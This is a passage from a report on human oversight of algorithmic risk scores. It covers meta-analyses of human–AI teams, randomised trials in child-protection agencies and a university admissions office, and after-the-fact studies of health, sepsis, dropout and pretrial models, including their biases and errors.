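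To improve on this model, a reviewer would have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a right one. The volunteers in the face-recognition experiment rejected about 79% of false matches at the strictest setting and 33% of true ones, a ratio of only 2.4. If both kinds of error were equally bad, their review would reduce total harm only if more than about 30% of the matches they saw were false. That threshold would be lower for an agency that considers a false match much worse than a missed one, perhaps because a match can lead to an arrest.

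### The average across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses differences in performance in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

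People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second comparison is slightly too strict, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be an overestimate. In tasks where people chose between set options, which most resemble case review, the shortfall was 0.27. In tasks such as writing or making images, people with AI did 0.19 better than the better of the two alone, though this could have been chance.

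How well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that Cabrera and colleagues had tested in the same way, two of which show the contrast clearly.

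| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, case review works worst where a model predicts better than an agency's staff, which is where the agency has most reason to use one. However, the averages combine experiments with very different results, and the researchers warn that the tasks studied may not resemble those in practice.

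Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they re-examined the 74 papers that had reported these experiments to see whether participants had any chance to learn. In the typical study, participants reviewed about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and were never told the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included a version in which participants found out the right answers.

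In studies where participants learned the outcomes, the person and model together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 worse in studies where participants did not. This difference could be due to chance or, because no study assigned feedback at random, to something else about the studies. *From model failure to system harm* mentions another meta-analysis from 2026, on people working with language models, which found possible benefits in some tasks but a great deal of uncertainty.

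### What helped reviewers

Neither explaining a model's output, which is a popular remedy, nor showing how confident the model was made a significant difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. *From model failure to system harm* also describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

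Explanations may be more useful to people who also see outcomes. In studies that provided both, Berger and colleagues found that the person and model together did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone. In studies with explanations but no outcomes, they did 0.31 worse. A plausible reason is that reviewers can't learn which explanations accompany errors without finding out which predictions were wrong. But only 24 of the 370 results came from studies that provided both explanations and outcomes, so the 0.30 estimate is very uncertain.

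Many agencies would struggle to provide such feedback because of selective labels and because some outcomes, such as loan repayment, take years. An agency could still give reviewers delayed results, or mix old cases with known outcomes into their work. Several professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they had no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

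Another approach is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance, and reports face-matching experiments in which wrong AI predictions sharply reduced performance. In two experiments on judging defendants, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) varied whether people made a judgement before or after seeing the AI's advice, and confirmed that incorrect advice affected their judgements (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*). Deciding first removes much of the saving from using a model, because reviewers must assess every case themselves.

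Warnings are easy to give, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that they reduce how much of an AI's bias people pick up. The professionals in Italy and Germany also received a warning, yet the generic model still influenced them, so a warning alone is unlikely to be enough.

Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of their associations between race and status before choosing candidates, a step similar to workplace training on unconscious bias. These participants picked Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13 percentage points more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. More time might also help, but the experiment didn't test this because everyone had four minutes.

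### How far the results apply to real reviewers

Most participants had little at stake. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that mistakes in its experiments harmed nobody, so participants may have had less reason to question the AI than they would at work. Many experiments also use students or online workers. However, the wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. Professionals may still behave differently at work, and only trials in their workplaces can establish whether they do.

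Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that laboratory participants usually see only a short list of relevant facts, while a judge also sees police reports, victims' statements and much irrelevant material. Real reviewers may be swayed by the irrelevant material, but they may also notice a decisive fact that the model lacks. Participants can't do that in an experiment that gives them the same facts as the model.

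The experiments also provide little evidence about model review. In nearly all of them, the researchers chose the model, and participants could only accept or reject its advice on individual cases. The professionals in Italy and Germany knew that their model was biased but could not ask for the other one. Sele and Chugunova's participants chose between a model and a person, but the researchers had made the two equally accurate. To test model review directly, researchers could hide a serious fault in the most accurate of several candidate models, give reviewers all the models with their targets, thresholds and error rates, and count how many reviewers find the fault.

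## Randomised trials in working agencies

In a field trial, professionals make real decisions with a model's score in some cases, chosen at random, and without it in the rest. If outcomes later differ between the two groups, the cause must be either the score or luck. Most such trials test whether a score helps. A recent trial in a university admissions office instead tested whether it matters which model produces the score.

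### Two models in one admissions office

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, worked with a highly selective US university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. Applications had risen, and the university had few standardised test scores after the pandemic. It wanted a score to help staff decide which files to read first and avoid overlooking strong applicants.

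Lee and colleagues built two models of the same type, with the same input variables, to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. They trained Model 1 on the university's decisions about the previous year's applicants and Model 2 on its decisions about those of the previous two years. Model 2 had a slightly higher AUROC on test data, 0.878 compared with 0.869, so an organisation that chose by AUROC alone would have picked it. The researchers considered both models defensible, because the older data used for Model 2 might have been out of date.

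Admissions officers saw the score as a number from 1 to 10, with 10 for the tenth of applicants most likely to get in. The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, and for about one in five the gap was three points or more. For each application, the researchers picked one of the two scores at random and showed officers only that one, without telling them which model it came from. Lowering some applicants' scores on purpose would have been unethical, but predictive multiplicity made this unnecessary because the university could reasonably have used either model.

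Lee and colleagues define "algorithmic sensitivity" as the effect on a decision of showing the more favourable of two predictions about the same person instead of the less favourable one. Let *H*ᵢ and *L*ᵢ be the higher and lower scores of applicant *i*, and let *Y*ᵢ be 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if not. Then

AS = average of [*Y*ᵢ(*H*ᵢ) − *Y*ᵢ(*L*ᵢ)]

over all the applicants on whom the models disagree. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one applicant, but because chance decided which score the officers saw, comparing admission rates gives an unbiased estimate. The measure doesn't require a correct answer, which is useful in admissions, where people disagree about who deserves a place.

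The table shows the results, with differences in percentage points and 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score (7,166) | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0.29 (−0.65 to 1.23) |
| Model 2 gave the higher score (7,139) | 4.3% | 3.7% | 0.56 (−0.34 to 1.46) |
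| All disagreements (14,305) | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.42 (−0.23 to 1.07) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the score officers saw largely did not affect their decisions, and that the trial rules out effects of more than about one percentage point. But only 4% of applicants get in, so at the top of the interval, showing officers the higher score would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The best estimate is about a tenth. The trial shows that officers did not simply follow the score, but it does not rule out an effect that applicants would care about.

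If the score influenced officers, larger gaps between the models should have had larger effects. Lee and colleagues found no consistent pattern, but their breakdown has the wrong sign in the rows where Model 1 gave the higher score. When recalculated from the admission rates, the effect of the higher score is −0.5 percentage points for a gap of one, +1.3 for two, +2.4 for three, +0.4 for four and −4.3 for five. Much of this is probably noise, since a far higher score is unlikely to hurt an applicant and the last figure depends on only 12 admissions. Still, the results for gaps of two and three are less reassuring than the published ones.

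### Good judgement or little weight?

A small effect could mean that the officers recognised when a score was wrong, or that they hardly used the scores. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores influenced decisions. However, the rates would have risen with the score even if every officer had ignored it, because the models were built to predict whom the university admits. Every application also came with a score, so there was no comparison group without one.

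Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether officers gave the score little weight or used it but discounted modest differences. The first seems more likely, because the university presented the score as a rough guide for allocating attention and never used it as a cut-off. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the files already contained most of the information the models used.

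The result is not evidence that the officers judged well either, because an officer who admitted applicants by coin toss would also have an algorithmic sensitivity of zero.

Under a different decision policy, the same two models could have produced very different results. If staff had read only the files with scores of 6 or above, the choice of model would have determined whether they read the file of an applicant who got a 4 from one model and a 7 from the other. The choice would also have affected some groups more than others, because Model 2 scored applicants from under-represented minorities, and those whose parents had not been to university, about half a point higher on average than Model 1 did.

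### A child-protection score in Colorado

Child-protection agencies in the US have to decide quickly which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and can't visit every family. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2026) ran a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and agreed on whether to send an investigator. They sent one about 30% of the time. For randomly selected households, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the predicted risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years.

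The developers of the score had considered random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and LASSO regression, a simpler formula that drops the less useful variables. They chose the LASSO because of its running time. That can be a good reason, since a team in a meeting can't wait long for a score. But the trial compared the LASSO only with no score at all, so it can't show whether either of the other two models would have protected more children.

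Removal was also a debatable target, because it is the agency's own decision and not a direct measure of harm. The developers chose it because it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's records. Grimon and Mills tested this choice against statewide hospital records that the developers did not have. In the group without the tool, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment, so the score carried information about harm.

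Access to the score reduced hospital visits for injuries by 21%, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children. This was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068; 95% interval from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the estimates showed a reduction in all six. The largest change was among the worst-affected children. The share of children in the top 1% of the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%.

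These results are encouraging but still tentative. An earlier draft of *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reported a 29% reduction in injuries. Earlier versions also reported a highly significant narrowing of health gaps between groups of children, but the researchers later traced that result to a problem with a software command. The corrected estimates still suggest narrower gaps but are not statistically significant.

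Grimon and Mills specified the hospital outcomes in detail six months after the trial ended but before they received the records, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2022), where economists record their plans. This limited their freedom to pick favourable outcomes, but the plan did not include the combined index or the test of the worst 1%. The researchers had also planned to test explanations of the score, with and without the score itself, but the agency asked them to keep to two groups for practical reasons.

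### How the Colorado teams used the score

Teams recorded looking at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. They didn't investigate more children overall, or more of the children with high scores, but they seem to have investigated different children. Among the children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool than without it. Since neither group of these children was investigated, the most likely explanation is that teams with the tool were better at recognising who was safe. Teams did not investigate about 70% of children, so this difference accounts for roughly 0.04 of the overall reduction of 0.05 standard deviations.

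Investigators' findings support the same conclusion. They found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. The investigators did not normally see the score, so the score is unlikely to have made them search harder.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new report. The model used past records but nothing from the current allegation. When the score was available, teams' notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". Almost all the benefits came in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

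A team could therefore learn from a score without following it. A family with a long history may get a high score, but another visit might achieve little if an investigator went there last month. This is similar to Meehl's broken-leg case, except that the workers here always had the current report, an important fact the model lacked.

The score may also have worked mainly as a reminder to think about family history. Grimon and Mills can't rule this out, although several results suggest that the number itself mattered. If a reminder was enough, a somewhat less accurate model might have helped almost as much, and the ranking of the candidate models would have mattered less than when and how the teams saw the score.

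### What the algorithm might have done alone

The trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided whether to investigate, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the family's history. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the result by ranking the children in the group without the tool by risk score and assuming that the agency would investigate the 30% with the highest scores.

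When this rule and the team agreed about a child, the researchers used the harm that occurred. When a team investigated a child the rule would have left out, the researchers assumed the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. When the rule would have investigated a child the team left out, the researchers subtracted an assumed benefit from the child's recorded harm. Nobody knows the size of that benefit, so they tried a wide range of values.

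Even on these assumptions, which favour the algorithm, children did slightly better when teams decided with the score than when the algorithm decided alone, as long as an investigation reduced harm by less than one standard deviation. That limit is high, since children who went into foster care differed from the others by only about half a standard deviation. But the difference between the teams and the algorithm was not statistically significant, so the paper's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is too strong. A safer conclusion is that full automation showed no advantage here. Full automation would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did.

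Grimon and Mills also considered a milder rule requiring the agency to investigate every child with a very high score. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average without the tool and about 0.1 above it with the tool. The rule might have helped many of the children left out when teams had no tool, but teams that could see the score seem to have achieved most of that benefit without it. The evidence for this is again weak (p = 0.070).

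### Supervisors in Northampton County

Supervisors in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, responded to a risk score much more directly. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Some supervisors' files included a score alongside the standard case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

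In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron describes the score as a nudge to pay particular attention to a family, not an instruction to remove a child. The score still increased removals among the children with the highest predicted risk of removal. If the county later retrained the model on these cases, the new data would appear to confirm the old predictions, as with the police patrols described earlier.

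The fall in later reports is good news, but reports are an imperfect measure of safety. In the Colorado trial, hospital visits related to harm fell while new reports to the agency did not change significantly, and Grimon and Mills conclude that reports are a noisy measure of children's welfare. In Northampton, foster care could also have reduced reports simply because a child no longer lived with the family. Hospital records would help show whether the children were safer.

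A local news report, *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*, describes a trial run in which the same county used a score more mechanically. Front-line staff did not see the score. When they decided not to pursue a report, a supervisor entered the case into the software and could drop it without reading the file if the score was between 1 and 8. Supervisors in Baron and colleagues' trial may not have used the score this way. The choice of model matters a great deal under such a rule, because a child who scores 8 on one model and 10 on another would get a second human review only if the county used the latter model.

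### Teams that had already decided in Douglas County

Douglas County, Colorado, ran a third child-protection trial for a year from February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The centre, which also developed the score in Grimon and Mills' trial, built a similar model for Douglas County, with the same target and 1-to-20 scale. Grimon and Mills report that Fitzpatrick and colleagues found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates in this trial, but that pandemic disruption and the method of randomisation left too little data to detect effects on children.

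The trial also produced an unusually direct record of people using a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings about 207 reports, some of which came with a score. They found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. A score of 16 prompted a worker to point out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts.

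Workers readily accepted scores that matched their own judgement and ignored those in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how often children with each score went into care, which would have made the meaning of a 12 clearer, but the workers discussed only the score.

When a score surprised them, workers usually explained it away. They often pointed out, correctly, that the model used no information from the current report. But some expected high scores because of parents' criminal records, which the model did not use either. Workers had received three hours of training on the tool, though some admitted they hadn't read the materials. People who don't know what information a model uses will find it hard to judge when they have information it leaves out.

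### Why the three counties differed

The table compares how the three agencies used their scores.

| | Grimon and Mills' county | Northampton County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | The team | The supervisor | The team |
| When they saw it | After hearing the report, before deciding | Alongside the case records | After an initial decision |
| Effect on decisions | Investigated different children, but no more of those with high scores | More placements and services for children at highest risk | High scores clearly changed two decisions in the transcripts |
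| Effect on children | Fewer hospital visits related to harm | Fewer later reports of maltreatment | Too little data to tell |

The two Colorado counties used such similar models that the model probably doesn't explain the difference between them. Timing might explain it, since laboratory studies suggest that people rely less on advice if they make up their minds first. In Douglas County, this order may have kept bad scores from misleading workers, but it may also have made good scores almost useless. However, nobody randomised the timing, and the transcripts come from soon after the tool's introduction, when workers were still getting used to it.

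In all three counties, the professionals could act as they wished regardless of the score. The trials therefore don't show what would happen if managers required staff to justify each override, or if caseloads grew so large that staff had no time to read the files.

### A pretrial score and a college advising programme

A trial in a US court gave a less encouraging result. Imai and colleagues (2023) tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial, by randomising whether the court provided it. Lee and colleagues report that providing the score had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behaviour.

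Grimon and Mills point out that the trial covered only one judge. More cases would measure that judge's response more precisely but would not show how other judges respond. Another judge might follow the score closely, which could make decisions better or worse. As in the admissions trial, a small average effect doesn't show whether the decision-maker ignored the score or already agreed with it.

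Lee and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University. Schechtman and colleagues (2025) estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information that the algorithm lacked. The advisers' style also affected how students did. These findings, like the Colorado trial, suggest that a score's value depends partly on what else the professionals know and how they use it.

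### Randomising the choice of model

None of these trials randomised whether anyone reviewed the choice of model. The child-protection and pretrial trials compared one score with no score. The admissions trial compared two models, but both were trained on the university's past decisions. If those decisions were unfair to some applicants, both groups in the trial would have had the same problem, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

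A direct test of model review would need many agencies. Researchers would randomly assign half of them to have a panel examine the candidate models and the decision policy before launch, and let the others choose a model in their usual way. They would then compare outcomes for the people affected. Such a trial would be expensive because the sample size is essentially the number of agencies, since even a county that follows 4,681 children makes only one choice of model.

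A single agency could run a smaller test when its reviewers disagree with the ranking. It could randomly assign households to the top-ranked model or the one the reviewers prefer, then compare what happens to the children. The admissions trial shows that an organisation can switch models from case to case without telling staff which one they are seeing. The smaller test would show whether the reviewers were right on that occasion, but not whether model review works in general.

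Even this smaller test could require a lot of data. Two good models will often lead to the same decision, so choosing one over the other is likely to have a smaller effect than introducing a score where there was none. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting half the effect takes four times as many people. With 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills only just detected a reduction in harm of 0.05 standard deviations. An agency would need nearly 19,000 to detect a difference of 0.025 between two models.

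## Studies of deployed models after the fact

Randomised trials are slow and need an agency's agreement in advance, so researchers often study a model that an organisation has already used for years. They compare its old scores with what later happened to the people scored. Such studies have found models that predicted the wrong target, models whose accuracy did not carry over to new places, and models that predicted well but brought little visible benefit. In one county, they also found staff correcting a model's mistakes.

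### A health score with the wrong target

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. The help is expensive, so they use risk scores to choose who gets it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

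At the cut-off for the top 3% of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The model did not use race. The gap arose because the model predicted the total cost of a patient's care in the coming year.

The developers used cost as a stand-in for need because sicker patients usually cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' behaviour all reduce the care that Black patients receive. A model that predicted cost correctly would therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the cut-off.

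A calibration check would not have revealed the problem, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same ($5,147 and $4,995, respectively, at the median score). Obermeyer told IEEE EMBS that basic diagnostics of the algorithm's performance would not have caught it either.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same data in the same way and changed only what each one predicted. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

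| Target | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, so ranking the models would have favoured the one trained on the target the organisation had already chosen. The differences in performance were fairly small, but changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

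The article's more famous figure comes from a simulation, in which removing the bias raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the next pair was equally ill. They chose the swaps using each patient's actual health that year, which no one could have known in advance, so the retrained models are a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

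The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a prediction target that combined cost and health, which reduced this excess by 84%.

Doctors could have corrected the original score, because they decided whether to enrol many of the patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors' review of individual cases therefore left most of the gap in place. Someone reviewing the model could have found the gap by comparing the health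 of Black and White patients with the same score.

The study did not measure whether a different target made anyone healthier. Like the programme, it assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Obermeyer and others reported a similar fault in 2020 in the formula that the US government used to distribute Covid-19 relief money. The formula relied on recorded infections, which were too low in poor urban areas where fewer people got tested.

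### A sepsis warning that worked less well in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to hospitals, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites.

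External validation means testing a model on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) describes how a University of Michigan team did this for the Epic model, using 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The model was poor at identifying which patients would develop sepsis, and its probabilities were badly calibrated.

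*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three external studies of the model and got an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The review found that the AUROC of Epic's model of unplanned readmissions fell much less, from a reported 0.73 to 0.70, so a supplier's figures can be roughly right.

The sepsis model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

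The model probably performed poorly in part because it used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so some of the model's apparent predictive ability came from the judgment of the doctors it was supposed to warn.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with the old version running silently alongside. The new version did better in all four systems, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

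The table shows its results when each system sets the threshold low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. A hospital therefore has to test both the model and the threshold on its own patients.

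The percentages in the last column also overstate how useful the alerts would be to a nurse on a ward, because a flag counts as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff would have to check or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The comparison may also favour the new version slightly, since only its alerts reached staff. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. But recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch,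 so this effect was probably small. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one, despite four years of unfavourable studies.

### A dropout warning that added little to knowing the school

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools a yearly estimate of each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about students and their schools and labelled each student low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with what happened to them.

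The system ranked students well. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. But the scores were badly calibrated, and the size of the error differed between groups. Among students with a true 80% chance of graduating, White students received scores of around 35% and other students around 60%. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have put White students ahead of equally at-risk classmates.

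Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label helped students by using a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The state gave the label to students whose estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of about three percentage points, was below 78.5%. Students just above and just below this cut-off were nearly identical except for the label, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would probably be due to the label.

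Among 1,888 students close to the cutoff, the label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6), so it may have had a useful benefit or none. The result applies only to these borderline students. It doesn't show how the label affected those at highest risk, or whether schools would have done better without the system.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. The second model gave every student in the same school environment the same score. They used each model to pick the 11% at highest risk from about 40,000 students set aside for testing, matching the share that the real system labelled high-risk. Of the students picked with individual data, 61% graduated on time,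 compared with 68% of those picked by school and district.

They argue that this difference doesn't matter for deciding whom to help. If tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, tutoring 1,000 students from either group would produce 50 extra graduates. Only students who were almost certain to graduate anyway would benefit less, and neither group had many of those.

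The argument assumes that tutoring adds the same number of points in both groups. Suppose instead that with tutoring, one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate on time succeed. Per 1,000 students in each group, about 49 more would then graduate on time in the group picked with individual data and 40 more in the group picked by school, so individual scores would make the programme over a fifth more effective. Perdomo and colleagues point out that the group picked by school had better attendance and test scores, and might respond better to help. That is plausible, but they had no data on which students responded.

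School-level targeting overlooks struggling students in good schools, but it is cheaper, easier to explain, and can direct money to smaller classes or better buildings. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers warn that the result may not apply in places with less segregated schools or a very different population, such as New York City. Still, any organisation can include a simple model like theirs among its candidates and check how much the complicated ones add.

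In an interview with The Markup (2023), Perdomo called school-level warnings a "much more actionable way" to improve graduation. Wisconsin's system ran until 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The state never prescribed what schools should do about a score, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the label's uncertain effect came from the predictions or from the help that followed.

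### Overrides during a software fault in Allegheny County

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-protection hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. If a child's score for predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the software had sometimes miscalculated the scores, mainly because database queries had wrongly returned zeros. The fault gave researchers a rare opportunity to study the use of wrong scores in real cases, since deliberately introducing such errors for an experiment would have been unethical.

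In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. A later version by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova has a stronger statistical analysis and covers 12,680 reports from before the tool's launch and 10,946 from after.

Workers paid attention to the tool. For reports whose correct score was high enough to require a supervisor's approval, the share investigated rose from 65% before launch to 77% after. For other reports, it fell from 61% to 49%.

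But the workers did not follow the tool blindly. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher than for reports with the same correct score and no error. These investigations were also more likely to end with the county offering services or reopening an old case, which suggests the workers had good reasons to investigate.

The results show that workers did not simply do what the screen recommended. They don't prove that the workers noticed the errors, because the fault did not affect families at random. A wrong zero makes no difference for a family with no history but can hide a lot about a family with a long one. The reports with scores that were too low may therefore have been more worrying in ways that any worker would have noticed.

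The evidence was less reassuring for reports where the software wrongly required a supervisor's approval. Workers seemed to investigate more of these reports, and fewer of the investigations led to services or a reopened case. The pattern is uncertain because there were only 41 such reports, but it weakens the 2020 paper's claim about overrides that needed approval.

The workers had advantages that most laboratory participants lack. They heard the caller's account and could look up the correct family records even when the score was wrong. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, and Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

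After launch, workers investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. This gap of nine percentage points was the same as before launch. If the county had investigated only the reports with the highest displayed scores, the gap would have been 15 points. The smaller gap doesn't establish that the workers' decisions were better for the children.

### Judges who used scores unevenly

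Kentucky made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but let judges override it. Albright (2019), as summarised by Fogliato and colleagues, found that racial gaps in detention grew after the scores were introduced, for two reasons. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more than other judges did.

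Black defendants can be released less often than White defendants even if every judge treats the two groups alike, because more of them may live in counties with stricter judges. Suppose one county has 900 White and 100 Black low-risk defendants, and its judges release 80% of each group. Another has 300 White and 700 Black low-risk defendants, and its judges release 50% of each group. Across the two counties, 72.5% of the White defendants are released but only about 54% of the Black defendants. A reviewer who checked each judge separately for unequal treatment would find none.

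Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The judges responded to the scores, but the hoped-for benefits did not clearly appear, partly because the judges were lenient with young defendants. Young people tend to get high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but many people also consider youth a reason for mercy. An override can therefore be reasonable even if it makes the prediction worse.

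In a more recent review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence on when this makes decisions better or worse. Unlike the Allegheny workers, the judges were not reacting to a known fault in the software, so researchers have no list of wrong scores to check the overrides against.

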